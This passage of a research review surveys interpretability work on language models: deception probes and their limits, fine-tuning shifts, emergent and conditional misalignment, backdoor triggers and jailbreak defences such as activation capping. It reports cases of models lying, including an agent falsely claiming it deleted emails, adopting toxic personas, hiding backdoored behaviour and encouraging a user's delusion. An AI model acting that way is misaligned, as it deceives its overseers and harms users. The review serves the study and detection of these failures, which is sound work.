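The 1% is a choice rather than a finding, because some threshold will leave 1% of ordinary answers above it wherever their scores lie. A probe calibrated this way can show that lies score higher than most ordinary answers, but not how active the direction is on ordinary answers. The contrast that defines a refusal direction has the same limitation.

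### Whether the probes generalize

A probe that detects one set of lies well often fails to detect another. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on honest and deceptive instructions and tested it on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced. In the hardest part of the benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed it does. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.936 on these denials, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

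Both numbers can be right because they come from different comparisons. The AUC compares lies with honest answers from the same dataset, while the threshold compares them with ordinary chat. If the lies scored 3, the honest answers scored 1, and the threshold were 5, the AUC would be perfect but the probe would never fire. On this kind of lie, the deception signal rises, but not to a level that would be unusual in ordinary chat.

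Results for tool-using agents are mixed. *AgentDecept* (2026) puts agents under pressure during office tasks and checks their final reports against what they did. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails and then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The researchers replayed sessions by Gemini models through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to its activations. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

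| Probe and kind of lie | AUC | Lies caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced probe, role-playing scenarios | 0.963 | 86.7% | 1% of ordinary answers |
| Al Zami and colleagues' probe, denied knowledge | 0.936 | 0% | 1% of ordinary answers |
| *AgentDecept*, fabricated results | 0.979 | 18.9% | 1% of neutral turns |
| Same probe, lower threshold | 0.979 | 56.8% | 2% of neutral turns |
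| Same probe, lowest threshold | 0.979 | 100% | 5% of neutral turns |
| *AgentDecept*, all three types of deception | 0.943 | 35.9% | 2% of neutral turns |

The perfect detection in the fifth row is less impressive than it looks, because there were only 37 sessions with fabricated results and the detection rate is per session while the false-positive rate is per turn. If a monitor flagged a session whenever one turn crossed the threshold, and turns were independent, a harmless session of 20 turns would have a 64% chance of a false alarm. GLM-4.7-Flash was also only reading what Gemini had done, so its activations can't contain Gemini's intent. They show that a model recognizes a misleading report when it reads one, which is useful for monitoring but gives little evidence about when a deceiver's own features are active.

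An average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate in the cases that matter. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from role-played characters who deny knowledge that they have. It flagged 88% of the lies about hazardous knowledge and only about 6% of all honest answers in that dataset. But it had learned to detect the words "I do not know", so it flagged 95% of the honest denials, in which the model truly didn't know, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

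### Intent, instructions and wording

Researchers still disagree about what these probes respond to. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content.

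Deceptive intent comes in several forms, though. Across ten datasets, the standard probe's AUC ranged from 0.984, on lies the prompt had asked for, to 0.374, on lies told under pressure. An AUC below 0.5 means honest answers tended to score higher than lies. Choosing the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers used the test results to choose. On synthetic data where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

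The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction. In one example, the prompt told the model to play a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The model truthfully answered a question about known software problems, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when an answer departs from what the role calls for, even if the answer is honest. That would also explain why the probe's AUC was below 0.5 on lies told in a role.

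Another possibility is that the probes mainly detect an instruction to deceive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on two new datasets. In the first dataset, the honest and deceptive examples contained the same answers and differed only in the system prompt. Four of the five probes had an AUC above 0.95. In the second, the answers themselves were honest or deceptive, and the best AUC was 0.706. Model size may explain part of the drop, since a probe from Goldowsky-Dill and others had an AUC of 0.964 on the second dataset in a much larger model.

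*Rift* (2026) offers the best evidence for a general deception signal. A probe built on a Qwen model also detected deception in two other model families, and the signal was largely shared across languages and across two ways of requesting a lie. Padding the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones ruled out length as the explanation. But both prompt formats tell the model to lie. A shared representation of "I have been told to lie" would transfer just as well, and it might not activate when a model lies without being told to.

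Finding one deception direction inactive may also not be reassuring, because a model can have many of them. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction that best identified deception and trained a new probe on what was left. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models.

### Honesty as a standing trait

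Work on role-played characters comes closest to measuring honesty as a disposition. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Following Lu and colleagues, they computed a vector for each character. The main direction of variation among these vectors cleanly separated the two groups, and the default Assistant was close to the honest characters. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

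One would expect this result if the model represents the Assistant as honest. However, all ten questions were about leaving things out, so honesty was always relevant. The result also shows only where the Assistant sits relative to other characters, as the Assistant Axis does, not how much honesty is present.

Such a direction may also represent a manner of speaking more than a disposition. Al Zami and colleagues built a similar direction in Llama 3.3 70B from a wider range of characters and tested it on replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Some of these replies were lies and some were true. The direction separated them with an AUC of 0.721, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. A direction based on whether the model knows the answer reached 0.793. Adding the character direction lowered the model's average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 in scenarios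 that gave it a reason to hide an unfavorable fact. But the steered answers also took on the deceptive characters' style, and this change in style may have lowered the score.

Another way to look for a default is to vary the instructions. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements true or false under neutral, honest and deceptive prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, average sparse autoencoder activity was almost the same under the neutral and honest prompts, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and quite different under the deceptive one. The honest prompt seems to have added little, perhaps because the model was already in the state the prompt was meant to produce. An equally good explanation is that there was little to improve, since accuracy on simple statements was about 97% under both prompts. They also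 report that more than 80% of the active latents were the same under the neutral and honest prompts. But they counted a latent as active if its average activation over a whole dataset was above one millionth, so this doesn't show how often any latent fired.

*Representation Tuning* (2024) compared a model's activations with an honesty vector at each token as the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the middle and later layers, the activations were moderately similar to the vector around the start of the response. After fine-tuning toward the vector, the similarity was strong in the layers that the training had targeted. The untuned result is compatible with a modest default level of honesty, but TruthfulQA is closely related to honesty, so the result is poor evidence of how active the vector is on unrelated inputs.

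No study appears to have reported the level of an honesty-trait direction on a broad sample of inputs unrelated to honesty, such as recipes, code and small talk, with and without the chat format. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the claim that honesty features are always active. Much of the data for a first estimate may already exist, because researchers routinely score everyday instructions on deception and character directions to set thresholds, but they tend to discard the level itself. For example, Natarajan and colleagues subtract the median score on Alpaca before comparing their probes, which sets the score of a typical ordinary answer to zero.

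## What fine-tuning leaves active on unrelated inputs

The usual level of activation along an honesty or refusal direction is hard to measure because researchers find these directions by subtracting activations on one set of texts from activations on another, which cancels whatever the two sets share. With fine-tuning, researchers can instead run the same text through the model before and after training and subtract the activations. This difference includes any change that training made equally on every text. Fine-tuning on one narrow task often shifts activations even on text unrelated to that task.

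### A constant part and a part that depends on the input

Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activation on text $x$ at some layer and token, and $h'(x)$ the fine-tuned model's activation at the same place. Then

$$h'(x) = h(x) + c + d(x)$$

where $c$ is a constant shift and $d(x)$ depends on the input. In practice, $c$ is the average of $h'(x) - h(x)$ over some collection of texts, and $d(x)$ is whatever remains.

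The share of the change that is constant is

$$\rho = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|c + d(x)\|^2\big]}$$

The value of $\rho$ is 1 if every text shifts by the same vector, and 0 if the shifts cancel out. Suppose training adds a vector of length 2 to every text, and a perpendicular vector of length 10 to one text in 100. Then $\rho$ is about 0.8, so the change is mostly constant on average, even though the rare vector is five times as long as the constant one.

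### Why training can favor the constant part

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Its push on a constant shift is an average over the $N$ training examples:

$$c \leftarrow c - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the activation, and $\eta$ is the step size. If every training document is about baking cakes, the gradients share a component that makes baking words more likely, while their other components differ and largely cancel. The data contain no legal contracts, so training does not penalize a shift toward baking on that kind of input.

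Adding unrelated text changes this. Suppose such text makes up a share $q$ of the data, and consider a shift of length $a$. On the narrow data it lowers the loss by $sa$. On unrelated text it raises the loss by $ka^2/2$, since the original model already predicts that text well and a small shift does little damage. The average loss is then lowest at

$$a^* = \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{s}{k}$$

The shift length that minimizes the loss is $s/k$ when the data has equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, and $10s/k$ when it has one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones. With no unrelated text, nothing in this simple model limits the shift. To lower the loss further on mixed data, the network has to learn a $d(x)$ that differs between the two kinds of text.

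*MetaSteer* (2026) derives a similar approximation for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In this approximation, training adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the original activation. According to the paper, such a shift can't produce arbitrary context-dependent behavior.

### Readable traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for constant shifts in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice or to hide a secret word in a guessing game. For each model, the researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through the original and fine-tuned versions. They averaged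 the differences in middle-layer activations separately for each of the first five tokens to estimate $c$ at each position.

The researchers interpreted these vectors by inserting them into the model while it processed a simple prompt and recording which tokens it then predicted. Depending on the type of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. Steering with the vectors also produced text that resembled the training data. For example, one model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. When steered, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a line about cat coffee.

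The researchers then asked a GPT-5 agent to work out what each model had been trained to do. A grade of at least 2 out of 5 means the agent identified the broad objective, and higher grades require specific details.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models, no traces | 39% | 1% |

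A causal test supports the explanation from gradient descent. In three small models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the component along the shift with its value in the original model. The loss on the training documents rose, so the shift had been lowering it. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of the models and rose slightly in the third, by about as much as when they replaced unrelated directions. Minder and colleagues describe the shift as a form of overfitting.

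Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, as the simple model predicts. One web text for every ten training documents reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. In one model, Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the traces but also made the model learn the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues say they can't be sure that mixing leaves no other artifacts.

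They warn against treating narrowly trained models as stand-ins for ordinary assistants. When they applied the same method to ordinary chat training, they found few or no traces. Such training covers many subjects and goals, so its examples have less in common for a constant shift to reflect. The shift from narrow training was also strong enough to remain readable when they compared the narrowly trained model with the base model, even though that difference also included all the effects of chat training.

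### How large the constant part is

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the shift on individual prompts, which can show how much it varies from text to text in a way an average can't. They used 20 secret-word models fine-tuned from each of four original models and compared neutral prompts with prompts about the game. Their measure is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned activations, divided by the typical spread among neutral prompts.

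| Original model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.088 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | 0.720 |

The training therefore changed activations on neutral prompts, but less than on prompts about the game. Because the measure is squared, the shifts on game prompts were only 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as those on neutral prompts. The neutral figures are best read as a rough upper bound on $c$, since they would also rise if the shift pointed in a different direction for each neutral prompt.

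A second result is better evidence of a constant change. Blasi Núñez and colleagues fed the differences to a model trained to describe activations in words, and checked whether the descriptions contained the secret word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Those tokens are the same in every conversation with that system prompt, so the change on them must be too, and later tokens can retrieve it through attention. But all the prompts were in the chat format, so the change could be present across dialogues and absent from other text.

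### Fine-tuning that acts like one steering vector

If fine-tuning mostly adds a constant vector, adding that vector by hand should reproduce its effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to choose either the risky or the safe option in invented scenarios that never labeled the options as risky or safe. Models trained this way can afterward describe themselves as risk-seeking or cautious, though nobody trained them to. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For most of the analysis, they corrected only one layer.

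They then compared the vectors that the correction added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In most tasks, nearly all pairs of these vectors were close to parallel. The correction could have used up to 64 independent directions, so it wasn't forced to use only one.

This is strong evidence of a single direction but weaker evidence of a constant shift. Wang, Engels and colleagues ignored the sign of the cosine similarities, and cosine similarity does not measure length. A correction that added 5 units along the direction on one text and −1 on another would give the same result. They got better evidence by training a single vector from scratch and adding it at the last token before the answer, regardless of the prompt. On the risk task, this worked at least as well as LoRA. In tasks about a disguised city or mathematical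 function, they added the vector only on the tokens of the city's or function's code name, so those results do not involve a shift on every input.

The most surprising case in Wang, Engels and colleagues' experiments was a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The vector was the same for every prompt, but the model chose correctly on almost all new examples of the task. They suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that the token attends to the trigger, if there is one, and receives information that favors risk. Restoring the original queries removed the effect, which supports this explanation. A constant change in activations can therefore produce conditional behavior, so behavior alone can't show whether training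 has made a constant or a conditional change. However, neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a backdoor.

Shifts that look similar across different kinds of text may also have different effects. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in to cues in a prompt when answering multiple-choice questions. Researchers averaged the shift from fine-tuning over questions without cues. Adding this average shift to the base model raised the rate from 0.18 to 0.87. The average shift over prompts that were not multiple-choice had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the first, but adding it raised the rate only to 0.28. The part of the shift that mattered for this behavior seems to have been mostly specific to the multiple-choice format.

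### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Constant shifts are a safety concern when they involve the model's character. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow, harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving malicious answers to questions about other subjects. One explanation is that the training amplifies a feature for a bad character, which affects everything the model writes.

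In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of incorrect advice in a field such as health, law or car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on pretraining text, to measure each latent's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most.

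The latent with the strongest effect is active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this "toxic persona" latent made it misaligned, while steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In the main comparison, the latent's activity increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Several other top latents represent sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

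Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining. They propose that amplifying a bad one makes the incorrect training answers more likely, but also produces the character's other behaviors. In the decomposition, $c$ would then point along a direction that already exists. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that such directions exist before fine-tuning, since trait directions from early in the pretraining of an OLMo model could still steer the final assistant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Misalignment training amplified latents for jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation, and suppressed some for safety and for being an assistant.

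This doesn't show that the toxic persona is active on every input. The 44 questions were unrelated to car maintenance, but most gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as by asking what it would do as ruler of the world. A feature that became active only when the model had such an opportunity would have given the same averages. Requests for recipes or translations would be a better test of constant activity. Many of the top latents do seem to stay active within a text, since they encode properties shared across long stretches of a document.

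When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers until the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment to almost nothing. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported similarly fast recovery but attributed most of it to differences in response length. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures.

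### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others took a different route in 2025. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes their method, they prompted a model to show a trait, such as being evil, and then to suppress it. The difference between the average activations is a persona vector, $v$. The change that fine-tuning makes along this vector is

$$\Delta = \hat v \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}[h'(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)]\big)$$

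where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. The expression in parentheses is $c$ for the chosen set of prompts, so $\Delta$ measures how much of the average shift lies along the trait. Chen and colleagues found that these shifts predicted how fine-tuning changed the trait in the model's behavior, and that steering along the vectors could control the change.

This kind of correlation can arise without a constant shift. If half the prompts moved 4 units along the vector and the rest did not move, $\Delta$ would be 2, the same as if every prompt had moved 2 units. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests the effect of a constant shift more directly by steering Qwen3.5-27B. The added vector can cause emergent misalignment, most severely at a moderate strength and in the middle layers. A constant shift is therefore enough to cause the behavior, though fine-tuning may produce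 it another way.

### Whether misalignment spreads evenly

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. They took 822 user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after training, compared with −0.07 in the original models. A constant shift toward a bad character might instead be expected to affect all subjects about equally.

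In an OLMo model, the misalignment directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. So there may be no single misalignment direction that every harmful dataset activates.

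The correlation with distance is weaker evidence against a constant shift within one model, because Li and colleagues measured how harmful the answers were, and the same shift can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. For comparison with fine-tuning, they also gave the original model a system prompt telling it to be evil, and found no trend with distance on average (−0.08). But the correlations ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, the trend was as strong as with fine-tuning (−0.65), even though the instruction was the same every time.

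### Traits tied to a trigger

Other training gives a model a trait that it shows only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip. The misaligned answers went beyond recipes, so the trait was broad, but it needed a trigger.

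Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the fine-tuning data had the same effect. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template. A model trained only on insecure code showed both kinds of change, with a rate of 20% on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompts resembled code.

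Inoculation prompting deliberately ties a trait to an instruction. During training, developers add a system prompt that asks for the bad behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already makes the bad answers likely, training changes the model's default behavior less. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way rarely show the trait by default but easily show it when told to be evil. Even the prompt "You write secure code" brought out the trait to some degree.

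A trait trained to appear with one trigger often appears with others too. Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Given the same instruction and a formatting cue from the training data, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. Without the instruction it almost never did, but the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the persona in a substantial share of answers. The model seems to have responded partly to the words the two instructions share. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine a trait to a newly invented token, but English synonyms of the token or a negated instruction often still brought out the trait. This effect varied widely between training runs.

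### What makes a change constant or conditional

The most important factor appears to be whether the training data include examples that call for the old behavior. If they don't, a constant shift lowers the loss on every example. If they do, the model can lower the loss by learning what distinguishes the two kinds of example, such as fish, a code template or an instruction. Anything the training examples share, including their format, can become part of the condition for the new behavior. The hidden-goal model had learned to act on the biases only in conversations, which may be why its bias feature was active in every dialogue but rarely elsewhere.

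When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. In another model, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the effect further.

Dubiński and colleagues propose that the effect of fine-tuning has an unconditional and a conditional component, and that adding benign data mainly reduces the first. These components closely match $c$ and $d(x)$, but the researchers measured only behavior. A small constant shift could also explain their results if it had no visible effect until a cue pushed the model further in the same direction. The toxic persona latent fits this explanation, because it became more active after fine-tuning on 5% bad data, while the model still behaved well on ordinary questions. If the explanation is right, the benign data shrank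 the constant part without removing it, and a monitor could detect the trait without knowing the trigger. If the change were entirely conditional, the monitor would detect nothing until the trigger appeared.

Measuring $\rho$ in a conditionally misaligned model would help settle this. Researchers would need activations from both that model and the original on plain text, ordinary chats and prompts with the trigger. Outsiders cannot get GPT-4o's activations, but Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the insecure-code result in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

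## Whether steady activity predicts aligned behavior

Fine-tuning can raise or lower a feature's activity on nearly every input, so developers could in principle train a model to keep its safety-relevant features active. That would be worth doing if steady activity made models more robust. Experiments so far show that increasing the activity of certain features on every token reduces harmful behavior, but they have not shown that models in which those features are naturally more active behave better.

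### Why a constant feature can't pick out failures

Suppose a feature is active in all of 1,000 conversations, and the model behaves badly in 30 of them. The feature was active in every one of the 970 good conversations, which might look like evidence that it keeps the model aligned. But it was also active in the 30 bad ones. If the activation $a$ equals $c$ in every conversation, and $y$ is 1 when the model behaves badly and 0 otherwise, then

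$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,y) = \mathbb{E}[ay] - \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[y] = c\,\mathbb{E}[y] - c\,\mathbb{E}[y] = 0$$

Learning that the feature is active should not change the 3% risk estimate. In a real case, the hidden-goal model's bias feature was active at the start of every dialogue tested, so an auditor couldn't have used it to predict which answers would end with an unwanted rhyme.

A feature can affect behavior even when its covariance with that behavior is zero. For example, it might be the reason that 30 conversations went wrong instead of 300. To test this, researchers need the feature's strength to vary. They can study existing differences in its strength, change it themselves, or compare models and checkpoints in which it differs.

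Natural differences in a feature's strength are hard to use to predict behavior when the feature is very steady. Suppose the true strength has a correlation of 0.5 with good behavior, and each measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the true strength has a standard deviation of 2, the observed correlation will be about 0.45. If it has a standard deviation of 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.10, even though the true correlation is still 0.5.

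### Position on the Assistant Axis and harmful answers

A model's position on the Assistant Axis varies enough for such a test, at least in role-play. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 conversation openings. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and had another language model judge the answers. They compared the first response's average projection onto the axis with the share of second responses that were harmful.

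Openings that moved the model further from the Assistant end led to more harmful answers. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in magnitude, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance in harm rates between openings. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Position was measured on the first turn and harm on the second, so position predicts behavior one turn ahead.

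Much of the remaining variance probably reflects what kind of character the model has become. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona allows a model to take on harmful traits but does not guarantee that it will.

The correlation doesn't show that position influences the answers, because the role prompt affects both. A prompt to play a demon moves the model's activations and also tells the model to answer as a demon would. The prompt is still in the context on the second turn, so the model can follow it whatever its position was on the first. Comparing only openings that share a role would remove much of this confound, since they differ only in the question. It would also address the smaller problem that ten openings with the same role are not ten independent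 cases.

Position also varies by language, even without role-play. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that a model's default position is closer to the Assistant end in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text. If being closer to that end makes a model safer, the model should give fewer harmful answers in those languages. But developers probably also have more safety training data for them, so this comparison is confounded too.

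### Comparing models on the same prompt

Comparing two models on the same prompt can avoid the prompt confound. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Each base model went through the same safety training twice, with only the order of the examples changed. The 150 resulting models each gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models that shared a pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

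To see whether refusal features explain the difference, they found each model's own refusal direction. For two models $i$ and $j$ from separate runs, they computed

$$L = -\mathrm{corr}_x\big(p_i(x) - p_j(x),\; y_i(x) - y_j(x)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the projection on the last token before the reply to prompt $x$, and $y(x)$ is the share of responses that do not refuse. $L$ is positive if the model with the larger projection on a prompt tends to be the one that refuses it more. Over 72 pairs, and after correction for sampling noise, $L$ was 0.575. The wording of the prompt can't explain this result by itself, since both models read the same words.

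The signal was informative only in a few places. At another layer, one token earlier, $L$ was 0.306, and on the template tokens before that it never exceeded 0.23. This fits a feature that is triggered strongly at specific moments better than one that is active throughout. $L$ also doesn't measure any constant gap between the models, so it would be the same if one model's projection were 5 units higher on every prompt.

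Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, instead kept the model and the attack fixed and varied the system prompt, giving the model one of five ordinary personality traits. None of the seven models they tested complied with a plain harmful request under any of these prompts. But one attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B 2% of the time with no system prompt and 58% of the time when the prompt described a conscientious personality.

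For Llama 2 13B, Park and colleagues trained a probe on the last token before the reply to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The average probe score under each system prompt correlated at 0.94 with the attack's success rate. However, they calculated that correlation from only six conditions and had trained the probe on the same prompts and attack. On 15 role prompts that users had shared online, the correlation fell to 0.61. Park and colleagues do not claim that the probe's direction causes anything. But their results show that a model can refuse every plain request while its resistance to attack varies greatly, so consistent refusals are poor evidence of a consistent internal state.

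### Activation capping

Researchers can avoid confounds like these by changing the activations directly. Lu and colleagues used this approach on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, while the same questions without a jailbreak got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering toward the Assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The model usually still engaged with the question but answered harmlessly. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

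The multilingual study found a similar effect across nine languages. Without steering, the model gave useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests. Steering toward the Assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%.

Steering of this kind moves every activation, including those that were already typical of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection is too low:

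$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to unit length, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation $h$ onto $v$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum for this projection.

In a two-dimensional example with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 4$, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6, which is 1.4 below $\tau$. Capping adds $1.4v$, giving (3.84, 2.12), whose projection is exactly 4. The activation (5, 2.5) has a projection of 5, so the minimum in the formula is zero and nothing changes. In both cases, the part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ stays the same.

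Lu and colleagues chose $\tau$ using the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and others from role-played characters. Of the percentiles they tried, the 25th gave the best balance of safety and capability. They say it is close to the Assistant's average projection, which is near the top of the axis, above most characters, so the threshold is probably high. That would mean they counted percentiles down from the Assistant end, because counting up from the lowest value, as is normal, would put the threshold below three-quarters of the responses.

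If the threshold is near the Assistant's average, around half of ordinary Assistant responses will fall below it and get a small push. Capping then holds the model at or above a typical Assistant level all the time, rather than only correcting extreme departures, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of enforced steady activity.

Capping a single layer did little, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 adjacent layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Performance did not drop on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

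Capping also helped in longer conversations without a jailbreak. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously.

The 60% figure may be slightly optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds using the same tests that produced it. Even a 60% cut from a starting rate between 65.3% and 88.5% leaves 26% to 35% of responses harmful, many times the rate without a jailbreak. Capping therefore keeps the model at the Assistant's usual position without making it as safe as it is normally.

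### Enforced and natural activity

Capping shows that raising the projection can reduce harm. It doesn't show that a model whose projection stays high without capping would be equally safe, or that the projection is what protects it. A jailbreak may lower the projection and also change the answer in other ways that capping doesn't block. If the projection stays high without capping, some earlier part of the computation must have counteracted the jailbreak, and that part could affect much more than one direction. Capping can also produce a combination of behaviors that might not occur otherwise. When Lu and colleagues replayed the insider-trading conversation with capping, Qwen still accepted the role of broker but refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

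*Persona Non Grata* (2026) shows how much the method of producing a state can matter. It gave models the same personas through a system prompt and through steering, and measured how often attacks succeeded:

| Persona | Set by system prompt | Set by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Reckless antagonist | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| Calm authority | 37.2% | 1.3% |
| Quiet idealist | 21.2% | 1.3% |

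In these cases, a persona's direction reproduced only part of the prompt's effect. If the same is true of the Assistant persona, enforcing its direction would reproduce only part of what makes the default model safe. That could explain some of the harm that remains under capping.

Chang and colleagues came closer to natural conditions by giving one model another model's refusal signal. For each jailbreak prompt, they adjusted the first model's projection to be as high or low, relative to its usual values, as the second model's was relative to its own. Most of these changes were smaller than one standard deviation, so they kept the projection within the first model's normal range.

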